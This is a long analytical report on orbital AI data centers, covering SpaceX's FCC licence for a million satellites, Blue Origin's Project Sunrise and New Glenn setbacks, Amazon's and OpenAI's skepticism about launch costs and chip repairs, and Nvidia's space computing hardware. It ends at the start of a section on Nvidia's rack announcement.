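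This is a sensible plan, but it fits badly with the licence. SpaceX did not say how many satellites it would start with or what measurement would make it stop. To keep its full authorization, it must have 100,000 in orbit by 2035, so it could lose the right to launch the rest if it paused for long to study the atmosphere.

### The night sky

The American Astronomical Society (AAS) also asked the FCC to refuse the licence. SpaceX says it aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, the limit astronomers have asked for. Brighter objects have lower magnitudes, and the faintest stars that most people can see in a dark sky are around magnitude 6. The company is testing shades and ways of tilting the panels and radiators so that they reflect less light toward the ground.

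The astronomer Geoffrey Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, considered a single five-gigawatt data center in orbit. With sunlight of 1,361 watts per square meter and panels that convert a quarter of it, it would need about 15 square kilometers of panels, equal to a square nearly four kilometers on a side. That is about 140,000 times the panel area of a current Starlink satellite. Marcy assumed that reflected light grows in proportion to area, which would make the data center about 13 magnitudes brighter than a Starlink satellite, or between magnitude -5.5 and -7. It would outshine Venus and look almost as wide as the Moon. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, it would stay visible for about 90 minutes after sunset. Marcy also wrote that it would hide stars for several seconds at a time, but an object four kilometers wide moving at orbital speed would cover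 a star for only about half a second.

SpaceX plans smaller satellites. By Marcy's method, a 167-kilowatt satellite would need about 490 square meters of panels, nearly five times as much as a Starlink satellite has. Allowing for their higher orbits, such satellites would appear at roughly magnitude 5 to 7. The brighter ones would be faintly visible in a dark sky, and most would be brighter than SpaceX's goal unless its engineers can make them reflect less light than Starlink satellites do.

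The number of satellites would then matter more than their brightness. In SpaceX's sample layout, more than 70,000 of the sun-synchronous satellites would be above the horizon at dusk in places where their orbits pass overhead, compared with the few thousand stars a person can see at once under a dark sky. Because the satellites would fly higher than Marcy assumed, some would remain in view for about two hours after sunset. Most of the satellites would be too faint for people to notice, but they would leave streaks in large telescopes' images.

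Shades will not help infrared telescopes, which detect the heat that the radiators give off, so more computing would brighten the infrared sky. SpaceX told the FCC that there is no widely accepted standard for infrared brightness and that it would work on one with the National Science Foundation. The AAS was also worried about stray radio signals from so many transmitters. This would be a smaller problem if SpaceX switched them on only when its lasers failed.

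### Why the FCC did not weigh these effects

The FCC ruled, as SpaceX had urged, that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions, but it exempts decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States. SpaceX argued that satellites qualify for this exemption, both in orbit and while they are coming down. It added that FCC rules already excused satellite licences from individual review except in extraordinary circumstances. The FCC then went further and voted to exempt satellite licensing from reviews under the Act, as SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported on October 1, eight weeks before the decision on Starmind.

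SpaceX's argument is stronger for collisions in orbit than for the satellites' other effects. Particles from burning satellites end up in the air above every country, including the United States, and Americans will see the satellites overhead. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews the effects of launches, but no US agency has clear responsibility for how bright a satellite is. The AAS called the decision dismaying and said the FCC should protect astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency". SpaceX's brightness goal and its promise to expand gradually are therefore largely voluntary.

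### The applications still waiting

The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Five are American and need FCC approval, which only SpaceX has so far. Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. SpaceX's licence covers about seven times as many as those two applications combined. CSE, an environmental group that filed *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* in September 2026, has also commented on proposals by Orbital Compute and Cowboy Space Corporation. The FCC says it will decide the remaining cases under its regular procedures.

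The decision is somewhat encouraging for SpaceX's rivals, because if astronomy and the environment are outside the FCC's jurisdiction in SpaceX's case, they are outside it in theirs too. SpaceX says that it never claimed exclusive use of any orbit and that there is room for several systems as large as its own. But later operators will have to plan around the satellites already in orbit.

The case also supports part of Musk's argument for putting data centers in space. In less than ten months, SpaceX got permission from a single federal agency for a constellation that could supply 167 gigawatts, instead of winning local permits site by site. The decision may not be final, because FCC staff issued it without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents can ask the commissioners to review it and then go to court, although the federal appeals court in Washington has rejected challenges to two earlier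 SpaceX licences.

The licence changes little for a company deciding where to run its AI in the next few years. It removes one obstacle for SpaceX, but SpaceX still needs approval for many more launches and has no orbital computing to sell. A customer who signed up today would be relying only on SpaceX's assurance that the satellites will be working before 2033.

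## Blue Origin and Amazon: support for the idea on a longer timescale

Jeff Bezos agrees with Musk that large data centers will end up in orbit, but he expects it to take much longer. He founded two companies with a stake in the question. Blue Origin, his private rocket company, has asked the FCC for permission to launch 51,600 data center satellites. Amazon, a public company that he still chairs but no longer runs, has more than 900 data centers on the ground. The head of its cloud business has argued against putting data centers in orbit in the near term.

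### What Bezos has forecast

In Turin in October 2025, Bezos forecast when construction of gigawatt data centers in space would start. Business Chief's *Why AWS' CEO Says Space Data Centres Are Not a Near Prospect* quotes him as saying it was more than 10 years away and "I bet it's not more than 20", which means between late 2035 and 2045. Musk's latest date for orbit becoming the cheapest place for AI, early 2029, is more than six years before the start of that range.

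Bezos's main reason was the same as Musk's, solar power around the clock with no clouds or rain. *The Bezos-Musk space rivalry is shooting for the moon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the historical pattern he saw, in which weather and communication satellites have already improved life on Earth and the next step will be "data centers and other kinds of manufacturing". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a weather satellite succeeds by seeing a whole continent at once, which nothing on the ground can do. A data center in orbit would mostly do the same work as one in Virginia, so it has to be cheaper or have a better supply of power.

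Bezos returned to the subject on CNBC on May 20, 2026, the day SpaceX published its prospectus. According to Quartz (2026), he called forecasts of two to three years "probably a little ambitious" and said nobody knew exactly how long it would take. He named two obstacles, the price of AI chips and the cost of launching them. Cheaper chips would help because the saving on power would be a larger share of the bill. Until both costs fell, he said, companies would need "as much terrestrial data-center capacity as you can arrange".

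He also joked about how Musk sets deadlines: "If you want it to be six years, say it's three." Bezos probably did not mean this as a forecast, but doubling Musk's timeline from Davos would give a date between 2030 and early 2032, well before Bezos's own range. "A little ambitious" is also mild criticism of a date so much earlier than his own, and he did not repeat his estimate of 10 to 20 years in the interview as Quartz reported it. He may have become more optimistic since Turin, or he may just have been polite about a rival. By May he also had a business reason to sound hopeful, because Blue Origin had its own application before the FCC.

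### Project Sunrise and TeraWave

Blue Origin filed that application on March 19, seven weeks after SpaceX. It calls the constellation Project Sunrise. According to the FCC's notice, the satellites would fly in circular, sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes between 500 and 1,800 kilometers. ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race* quotes the company's reasons, which include "always-on solar energy" and the lack of land costs.

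Putting every satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit fits that argument better than SpaceX's sample layout, which puts only half of SpaceX's satellites in such orbits. But Blue Origin would have to use dawn-dusk orbits to get nearly constant sunlight.

Blue Origin also claims less for its satellites than SpaceX does. SpaceX told the FCC that orbital data centers were "the most efficient way" to meet the demand for AI computing. According to *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites* (Forrester, 2026), Blue Origin wrote of an "insatiable demand for AI workloads" but described its satellites as a complement to data centers on the ground. A complement does not have to be cheaper than those data centers, as long as some customers cannot get enough capacity from them.

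The Sunrise satellites would need TeraWave, Blue Origin's planned communications network of 5,408 satellites, to reach those customers. A request would travel from the ground to a TeraWave satellite and on to a Sunrise satellite, which would run the AI model and return the answer by the same route. The Sunrise satellites would also exchange data with one another by laser. Particle.news' *Blue Origin Seeks FCC Approval for 51,600-Satellite ‘Project Sunrise’ Orbital Data Centers* notes that they would use their own radio links only for tracking and control.

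SpaceX already has Starlink for this purpose, while TeraWave has no satellites in orbit yet. Blue Origin was still aiming to begin deploying TeraWave in the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026). GeekWire's *Satellite constellation* explains that Blue Origin also plans to sell fast connections to large companies, governments and data centers on the ground, so TeraWave could earn money before any Sunrise satellite flies. Sunrise's satellites, however, could not deliver their results without TeraWave or a deal with another network.

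Blue Origin gave few technical details, so any estimate of the full constellation's computing power is a guess. If each of the 51,600 satellites supplied 167 kilowatts, the figure implied by SpaceX's reported rack order, the total would be about 8.6 gigawatts. That is less than the 10 gigawatts Musk says SpaceX could add on the ground in 2027 alone.

Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines, as SpaceX had done without success. If the FCC approved Sunrise in 2027 with deadlines at the same intervals, Blue Origin would need one satellite in orbit by 2034, 5,160 by 2036 and all of them by 2041. This timetable fits Bezos's forecast far better than Musk's, since Blue Origin could hold a licence for years before it had to build much.

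The American Astronomical Society (2026) asked the FCC in May to deny the application. After the FCC's ruling on Starmind, that objection is unlikely to succeed. SpaceX's head start is a bigger problem, because SpaceX may fill orbits up to 1,002 kilometers while Blue Origin waits. Blue Origin would have more room above that altitude, but failed satellites there stay up for centuries or longer. The company has promised to bring each satellite down within five years of the end of its working life, but it can do so only if the satellite still responds to commands.

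### New Glenn after the explosion

These plans depend on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, which has been out of service since May. The rocket reached orbit on its first flight, in 2025, but Blue Origin failed to recover the booster. That November it launched two NASA probes toward Mars, and the booster landed successfully. In 2026 its upper stage released a communications satellite into the wrong orbit, and the satellite's operators had to steer it into the atmosphere to burn up.

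On May 28, eight days after Bezos spoke to CNBC, a New Glenn rocket exploded during a static-fire test, in which the engines run while the rocket stays clamped to the pad. Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) reports that the explosion destroyed the rocket and damaged New Glenn's only working launch pad, at Cape Canaveral in Florida. At the end of June, Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, presented a plan to redesign the pad and resume work there later in the year, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026).

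The date of New Glenn's next flight changed several times in the autumn. In early October, Bezos told Fox News that the rocket would fly in December (Lenta.ru, *Blue Origin возобновит запуски New Glenn*, 2026). Three weeks later, SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026) gave November as the target. On November 6, EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) reported that the target was now January. Washenko (2026), in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*, attributed the delay to slow repairs. Bezos considers Musk's timetable too ambitious, but he is likely to miss his own December date, which he gave less than three months ahead.

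The pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast that runs to 2045, but it has left a queue of launches. Amazon had already booked 24 New Glenn flights for its internet satellites. Blue Origin also has to launch its lunar lander for a NASA test planned for 2027, and TeraWave is supposed to start that year.

Customers have still kept signing up. On November 19 Google chose New Glenn for Suncatcher's first launch on a large rocket (Beals, 2026, *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*). EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) dates the mission to the first quarter of 2029 and says each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as one data center rack. Blue Origin can therefore earn money from orbital computing without having built a data center satellite itself.

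Two weeks later Amazon ordered 120 more flights, starting in 2029. Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026) cites Ars Technica's estimate that the contract could exceed $10 billion. Seventy of the flights are to use a larger New Glenn that has nine booster engines instead of seven and has never flown. Amazon (2026) expects the 120 flights to carry more than 5,000 satellites, all for internet and mobile phone service.

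At about 42 satellites per flight, Sunrise's 51,600 satellites would need some 1,240 launches, ten times Amazon's order. At Amazon's price, those launches alone would cost about $100 billion. The launch cost could be higher, because a satellite with a full rack of chips would probably be larger than an internet satellite. Bezos has financed Blue Origin for 25 years mainly by selling his Amazon shares. He told CNBC that it was a good time to consider outside investors, and a project this large would be a strong reason to find some.

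### Garman's objections

Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud business. He spoke at Cisco's AI Summit in San Francisco on February 3, the day after SpaceX announced its merger with xAI. Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, asked him whether putting data centers in orbit could avoid some of the obstacles to building them on the ground, where permits and power take a long time to get.

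Garman accepted the benefits of orbit, including unlimited power and what he called "easy cooling". He could have disputed the cooling, which is one of the harder problems in orbit. Most of his objections were about launching the equipment. "I don't know if you've seen a rack of servers lately: They're heavy," he said, as quoted in *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back* (Oreskovic, 2026). Launching that weight was "just not economical", according to *Garman vs. Musk* (Çıtak, 2026). He added that there were not yet enough rockets to launch a million satellites. Blue Origin might help, he said, but "they have to get their cost way down".

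This is a strong argument for the next few years, and Bezos made much the same point about launch costs in May. The weight of a rack will matter much less if SpaceX can make Starship flights cheap.

Garman's other objections are weaker. He said that humanity had never built a permanent structure in space. The International Space Station has been in orbit since 1998, and Musk's plan doesn't require a permanent structure, because SpaceX would replace the satellites every few years. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reports that he also mentioned latency, the delay before an answer arrives. A signal takes about seven milliseconds to travel to a satellite 1,000 kilometers overhead and back. Relays would add to that, but a chatbot often needs several seconds to write its answer, so few users would notice.

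Garman left open the possibility of orbital data centers in the long run, telling the audience that there were "a lot of compelling ideas" behind them and that everything depended on the timeline. His view is compatible with Bezos's forecast, although he gave no dates. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his business sells computing from data centers on the ground.

Amazon's satellite division had criticized SpaceX's FCC application for requesting orbits that SpaceX was unlikely to fill. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) correctly attributes the criticism to Amazon, whereas Forrester attributed it to Bezos and noted that Blue Origin filed for Sunrise only days later. Amazon and Blue Origin are legally separate, so Blue Origin did not contradict itself. But the same criticism applies to Sunrise, though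 it is about a twentieth of the size of SpaceX's proposal.

### Building on the ground while waiting for orbit

Amazon's spending is consistent with Garman's argument. In July it raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that even that much spending would not meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after such investments, had fallen from $18.2 billion a year earlier to minus $7.6 billion.

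On December 1 Garman announced that AWS would deploy another two million Nvidia chips over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If they were all installed in 72-chip racks, with each rack drawing 167 kilowatts, they would need about 4.6 gigawatts. That is more than half of what the Sunrise constellation might supply around 2041, and it excludes the chips AWS designs itself.

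If orbit became the cheapest place for AI by early 2029, as Musk predicts, Blue Origin would be launching Google's first large Suncatcher mission and starting on Amazon's order, while SpaceX would already have its own satellites, rockets and network in service. Amazon's data centers would still have value, because AWS would already have paid for the chips and could keep running them as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. SpaceX could undercut AWS on new capacity, though probably not by much, given the price of chips.

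Amazon would face a more serious problem if it could no longer get enough power on the ground, because SpaceX could keep growing in orbit while AWS turned customers away. Amazon could buy launches from SpaceX, as it already does for some of its internet satellites, or rent computing from it, but either way it would depend on a direct competitor. New Glenn is meant to be an alternative, but Amazon's new flights do not start until 2029, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026) describes an industry already short of rockets.

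If Musk's dates are wrong, waiting spares Amazon the large expense of satellites that compute at a loss, in years when its cash is short and it can sell all the capacity it builds on the ground. Blue Origin would also lose little. It has to repair New Glenn anyway for NASA and Amazon, TeraWave has other potential customers, and Sunrise costs almost nothing while it remains an application. Bezos may benefit most if orbital data centers become competitive in the early or middle 2030s, because Blue Origin could by then have been flying regularly for several years and would not have paid for the early failures.

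Bezos is protected whether or not computing moves to orbit, because he owns Blue Origin and a large stake in Amazon. Amazon's other shareholders lack this protection, because they pay for the data centers on the ground, and their company will be one of the largest customers for Blue Origin's rocket, but any profits from Project Sunrise will go to Bezos and whatever outside investors he brings in.

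## OpenAI: why Altman called the idea ridiculous

Sam Altman's best-known remark about orbital data centers came in February 2026, when he called the idea "ridiculous". He had been more open to the idea in 2025, when he speculated about it on a podcast and reportedly explored a deal with a rocket company. By the time he called it ridiculous, its main promoter was Elon Musk, Altman's rival and opponent in court.

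### The answer in Delhi

At the Delhi summit in February, Altman answered a question about the plan of SpaceX, which had become a competitor by merging with xAI earlier that month. He called the idea ridiculous "with the current landscape" because of the cost of launches and the difficulty of repairs. But he added that "there will come a time", according to Fox Business.

Later in the discussion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman defends AI’s resource consumption and ridicules Musk’s plan* (2026), Altman called the claim that a single ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water "totally insane." He accepted that AI's total energy use was a fair concern and called for a faster move to nuclear, wind and solar power. He and Musk disagree about where to generate the additional electricity that both think AI needs.

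### Launch costs and the price of power

Altman argued that a company would currently pay more to do the same computing in orbit than on Earth. His argument assumes that orbit's main advantage is cheap, steady power, and that launching a data center costs more than that power would save compared with buying electricity on Earth. In the longer quotation in TechRadar, he called this "very rough math" and gave no figures.

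Altman was talking about current conditions, and both sides of his comparison are changing. CNN pointed out that launches are getting cheaper while AI data centers on Earth are getting more expensive to build and run. Deutsche Bank, cited by Fortune (2026), considers the obstacles to orbital data centers more a matter of engineering than of physics. Neither point contradicts Altman, but both mean his argument will weaken over time.

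How far launch prices would have to fall is uncertain. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* modeled a gigawatt of computing in several scenarios. It found that data centers in orbit could compete with those on the ground, under optimistic assumptions for the ground, at around $100 a kilogram if servers and cooling systems also became somewhat lighter. Orbit might be cheaper at $50 a kilogram with much lighter hardware. SpaceX's two targets for Starship, $185 and about $270, are both higher. If Forethought is right, SpaceX could meet either target without overcoming Altman's objection.

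People who work on orbital computing largely agree with Altman about this. Сизов (2026), in *Альтман і Маск полаялися в соцмережах через космічні ЦОДи*, reported in July that startup founders, Google's engineers and independent engineers who had done the calculations all said orbital data centers will not matter much until rockets are far cheaper and companies can mass-produce the satellites at low cost. The founders' agreement counts for more than Altman's opinion because they are raising money to build these data centers.

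Sizov also reported that SpaceX had admitted to investors that it might have to throw away Starship's upper stage on every flight for some time. The outlook has improved since SpaceX caught an upper stage in November.

Altman's comparison assumes that a company can buy enough power on Earth, which Musk disputes. A company that couldn't get enough might accept a high launch price rather than leave its expensive chips idle. Altman's argument works for OpenAI as long as the company can keep finding power and places to build.

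### Broken chips

Altman's other argument is about repairs. According to Heise, he said AI chips still break very often. A technician can replace a broken chip on the ground, but nobody can do so in orbit at a reasonable cost. An orbital data center would therefore lose capacity throughout its life, and revenue from the chips that still worked would have to cover the cost of the whole satellite.

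An operator can plan for these losses by launching more chips than it needs and never repairing any. SpaceX intends to replace its satellites every few years anyway, by which time their chips would be out of date. The cost of this approach depends on how often chips fail, and Altman did not give a failure rate.

If 5 percent of the working chips on a satellite failed each year, about 77 percent would still work after five years. On average, about 88 percent would be working over that period, so each unit of computing would cost roughly 13 percent more than if none had failed. If 20 percent failed each year, only a third would be left after five years, and computing would cost about two thirds more. An operator could tolerate the lower failure rate, but the higher one would ruin most business plans.

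Frequent chip failures would do much more damage to training than to inference. If a chip fails during inference, another satellite can take over the request, but in a large training run, a single failure can force the whole job back to its last saved point.

Parts other than the chips also break. If each satellite carries one rack of 72 chips, as SpaceX seems to plan, a leaking coolant pipe or a faulty power supply could disable all of them. On the ground, such a fault might take an afternoon to fix. Cheaper launches would reduce the price of a replacement satellite, but the operator would still lose a rack of chips, the most expensive thing on board.

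### What Altman said and did in 2025

In July 2025 Altman appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, *This Past Weekend*. According to GeekWire, he guessed that data centers would cover much of the world over time, then suggested that "maybe we put them in space". He also imagined a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that would capture much of its energy. He was speculating and didn't mention dates or costs.

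That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had also looked for a rocket company and named Stoke Space, a startup near Seattle that was developing a fully reusable rocket called Nova. According to GeekWire's account of the report, talks with Stoke began in the summer, picked up in the fall and were no longer active by December. Altman had looked into raising money for either a partnership or a controlling stake. Gizmodo put the potential investment at billions of dollars, and Fortune wrote that he had considered buying the company.

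These articles all rely on the Journal's report, which cited unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Stoke would not comment. The story is plausible, partly because Stoke had gone through Y Combinator, the startup program that Altman used to run. But the reporting supports only the claim that he explored a deal, and nobody has reported a formal offer.

Even if the report is accurate, it does not make Altman's remark in Delhi a reversal. GeekWire expected Nova to fly for the first time in 2026, so a stake in Stoke would have been a bet on launches some years away. Altman could have made that bet while thinking that orbital data centers will make sense someday but not this decade. His tone did change, though. In 2025 he talked about the distant future without mentioning the obstacles, and in 2026 he began with them.

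Gizmodo wondered whether Musk's plans or the failed deal had changed Altman's mind. GeekWire suggested that the talks might have ended because OpenAI had a more urgent priority. In the week of the Journal's report, Altman had told the company to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, because Google's Gemini had become a serious competitor. Altman has not explained his change of mind, but his commercial interests had shifted. A deal with Stoke could have given OpenAI its own way into orbit, whereas by February the company best placed to profit from the idea belonged to Musk.

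### The exchange with Musk in July 2026

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others in 2015, as a nonprofit laboratory. In *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) traces their feud to 2018, when Musk offered to take control of OpenAI and the other founders refused. Musk left the board and stopped the funding he had promised. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission, and asked for $150 billion in damages, to be paid into a charitable trust. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether his accusation was true. Musk says he will appeal.

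The argument about data centers in space began with an unrelated lawsuit. On July 10 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of stealing trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Musk responded with a series of posts on X calling Altman a scammer. Altman replied the next day that Musk was the one selling stock market investors on "short-term space datacenters". Musk answered, "We start flying them next year", and added more insults.

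By saying "short-term", Altman kept to his position from February. How fair the accusation was depends on where investors got their information. The warnings in SpaceX's prospectus were reasonably candid, but investors who relied on Musk's forecast at Davos were investing on the basis of a timetable that many specialists reject.

Musk's answer did not address the accusation. Altman had doubted that AI satellites would soon be a serious business, and a first launch would be little evidence either way. He had not denied that SpaceX could fly one in 2027.

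Altman had competitive reasons to attack the idea. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, the month SpaceX sold its shares, so the two companies were competing for investors as well as customers. An investor who believed Musk's dates would expect SpaceX to have a large cost advantage over OpenAI by 2029. Altman's opinion of SpaceX's prospects is therefore unreliable, but this doesn't affect his arguments about launch costs and repairs, which others can check.

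### Campuses and rented capacity on the ground

OpenAI gets its computing from large campuses on the ground and from other companies' clouds. Its best-known project is Stargate, a venture of roughly $500 billion that began with OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the investment firm MGX and SoftBank, whose founder has also dismissed orbital data centers. In August 2026, *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*, an article in the small trade publication Compute Forecast, reported that OpenAI no longer relied mainly on Stargate and was leasing more capacity from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI was still developing more than half a dozen sites, including its main campus in Abilene, Texas, and another in Wisconsin.

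The size of the plan has changed even more than its form. According to Compute Forecast, OpenAI once projected about $1.4 trillion of spending on computing through 2030. It cut this to roughly $600 billion in February, the month of Altman's remark in Delhi, and had raised it to about $750 billion by August. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) cites a projection that technology companies will spend more than $5 trillion on data centers on Earth by the end of the decade.

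Denning (2025), in *Altman's AI power grab is tone-deaf and infeasible*, criticized Altman's reported target of 250 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2033, about a third of peak demand on the entire US grid. The target is one and a half times what SpaceX's million satellites would supply at 167 kilowatts each, and its date is seven years before the FCC's deadline for launching the last of them. If OpenAI needed that much power that soon, Musk's warning about the limits of the grid would apply to OpenAI more than to almost anyone.

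The newer budget of $750 billion is far too small for such a target. Cape Fear Advisors' estimate of what SpaceX would have to spend in 2027 implies a price of at least $20 billion for each new gigawatt on the ground. At that price, OpenAI's budget would pay for fewer than 40 gigawatts. Building even that much will be hard, but OpenAI can spread the construction over several states, countries and suppliers.

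Leasing also keeps the cost of being wrong about orbit fairly low for OpenAI, because it could later rent capacity there too. It may not rent from SpaceX, however. SpaceX already has AI rivals among its customers, but EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Musk put expected sales to OpenAI at zero in November. That forecast doesn't mean SpaceX would refuse to sell, but OpenAI would be taking a risk if it counted on Musk for capacity it could not get elsewhere. It would therefore have more reason than most to hope that Google, Blue Origin or a startup succeeds in orbit too.

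### Robots that build data centers

Altman's long-term answer to the shortage of computing is to automate construction on Earth. He discussed the idea with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview published on October 29. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will direct its robotics program at building data centers. AI would control robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and put up the buildings. Altman said such "self-replicating data centers" were "within grasp".

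The phrase describes a loop in which data centers run the AI that controls the robots, and the robots build more data centers, including their chips and power equipment. If people did little of the work, each new center would cost less, and construction could speed up as the number of robots grew. Power on Earth might also get cheaper, which by Altman's reasoning would delay the point at which data centers in orbit make sense.

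Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labor, were holding data centers up. Altman answered that robots could solve the shortage of parts "over a long period of time" by making more of them. That is a reasonable answer about parts, since turbines, memory chips and transformers all come from factories. But Altman said that memory makers in particular were slow to expand because they remembered nearly going bankrupt after building too much. Robots might make new factories cheaper, but the owners would still have to believe that demand would last.

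Altman's answer did not deal with permits. A town that rejects a data center built by people will probably reject one built by robots, perhaps more firmly if it brings fewer construction jobs. His plan is also as speculative as Musk's, since it depends on robots that have yet to build a data center, while Musk's depends on a rocket that has reached orbit twice. But OpenAI can keep hiring people to do the work in the meantime, so it can wait for robots more easily than Starmind can wait for cheap launches.

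### Voters against data centers

In August, Altman told *Time* magazine, "Clearly, people hate data centers — right now, at least." *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) describes protests against $130 billion of data center projects. The protesters are worried about water, pollution and the cost of living, and believe that only a few wealthy people will benefit.

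In the US midterm elections in November, voters angry about data centers approved around 40 new measures that restrict or ban them, according to *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres* (Kitson, 2026). At a conference in Menlo Park, California, on November 16, Altman said that the way companies were building data centers and dealing with communities was "not working for people". He had "a lot of sympathy" for those who did not want one nearby, but he expected the centers to get built because "we have a giant country" with plenty of space.

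Musk treats the same anger as an argument for putting data centers in orbit, but his company is exposed to it because almost all its AI computing is in and around Memphis.

Altman is right that the country has room. The measures apply only where voters passed them, and a developer can go to another county or state. But an AI campus also needs a large power supply, a fast data connection and, in many designs, water. Places that have all of these, and whose residents want a data center, are much rarer than empty land. Moving a project can delay it by years, and that delay may matter more to OpenAI than the price of electricity, because some of its competitors already have their sites.

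Kitson cites Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about the industry, who estimates that 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 data centers planned in the United States, or 80 to 100 projects, "will not happen". If each were an ordinary commercial building drawing 13 megawatts, the loss would be only 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts, about what the 6,000 racks SpaceX has reportedly ordered could use. But AI campuses are often many times larger and tend to attract the most opposition, so the loss in computing power could be well above 10 percent.

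Even a much larger loss would not lead OpenAI to move computing to orbit soon, because there is no orbital capacity to rent. In the next few years, opposition is more likely to push projects to friendlier states or abroad, and to raise the rents that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle can charge for sites that already have permission. It could also lead companies to offer residents more, such as by paying for new power plants so that household bills do not rise. If voters keep blocking sites into the 2030s despite such offers, OpenAI may want computing in orbit before launches are cheap enough to meet Altman's test.

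## Nvidia: selling computers for orbit while calling the economics poor

Nvidia sells chips for data centers in orbit and on the ground, so it does not have to choose between them. Jensen Huang has alternated between doubt and enthusiasm about orbital data centers from one month to the next, while his company has announced steadily larger computers for them.

### What Huang has said

In November 2025 Huang called AI computing in space "a dream". On an earnings call in February 2026, he told investors that "the economics are poor today, but it is going to improve over time", as TechRepublic reported. The next month he announced that space computing "has arrived".

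The February and March remarks conflict less than they seem to, because they were mostly about different things. In February Huang was assessing data centers in orbit as a business. In March he said that "intelligence must live wherever data is generated", which is an argument for putting computers on satellites that take pictures or collect other data. Nvidia already sold computers for that. But Huang blurred the distinction by mentioning orbital data centers in the same statement.

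A supplier can sell computers for orbit and call the economics poor without contradicting itself, because customers may buy the computers long before computing in orbit is profitable. A startup may need to test its design, for example, and SpaceX may want practice before Starship makes launches cheap.

Huang's February remark deserves more weight than his March slogan because he had little to gain from telling investors that a possible new market was unprofitable. But he did not say when he expected the economics to improve, while Musk, Bezos and Altman have all given dates or decades that could turn out to be wrong.

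### The products announced in March

The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module combines a Rubin GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculations, with a more general processor. Nvidia intended it to run large AI models in orbit and analyze large streams of data from scientific instruments. Nvidia says the module's GPU can do up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100 when running trained models in space.

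That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the H100 came out in 2022 and is two generations older than Rubin. Nvidia also gave no figure for the module's power draw or weight in the announcement, so the comparison does not show how much more computing a satellite would get from each square meter of solar panel. Customers could not buy the module yet.

Two smaller computers were already on sale. Jetson Orin is a compact, low-power module that can interpret camera images or help a spacecraft navigate. IGX Thor is sturdier and more powerful, built for missions where a failure would be dangerous or expensive, and it has safety features that Jetson Orin lacks or has in simpler form. Nvidia also promoted a chip for ground stations and data centers, because much satellite data still ends up in archives on Earth.

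Nvidia named six companies that use its products for space missions, and the companies describe varied uses. Kepler Communications uses Jetson Orin to manage and route data through its satellite network, and Sophia Space builds it into computers that other companies can rent in orbit. Aetherflux plans to use the Space-1 module for solar-powered computing. Starcloud, whose plan is the most ambitious, intends to run both training and inference in orbital data centers.

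Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* reported in March that Nvidia had sent processors into space only once before, when an H100 flew on a test satellite in November. That count is too low if it includes small computers, because Nvidia's hardware was first used in orbit in 2018, according to the company's technical post from December (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia therefore has years of experience with small computers in space, but much less with the powerful chips that an orbital data center would need.

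### From one module to a full rack

On August 24 Nvidia moved from single modules to a whole rack, announcing that SpaceX's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, would base its first Starmind satellite on an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72 (Nvidia, 2026).

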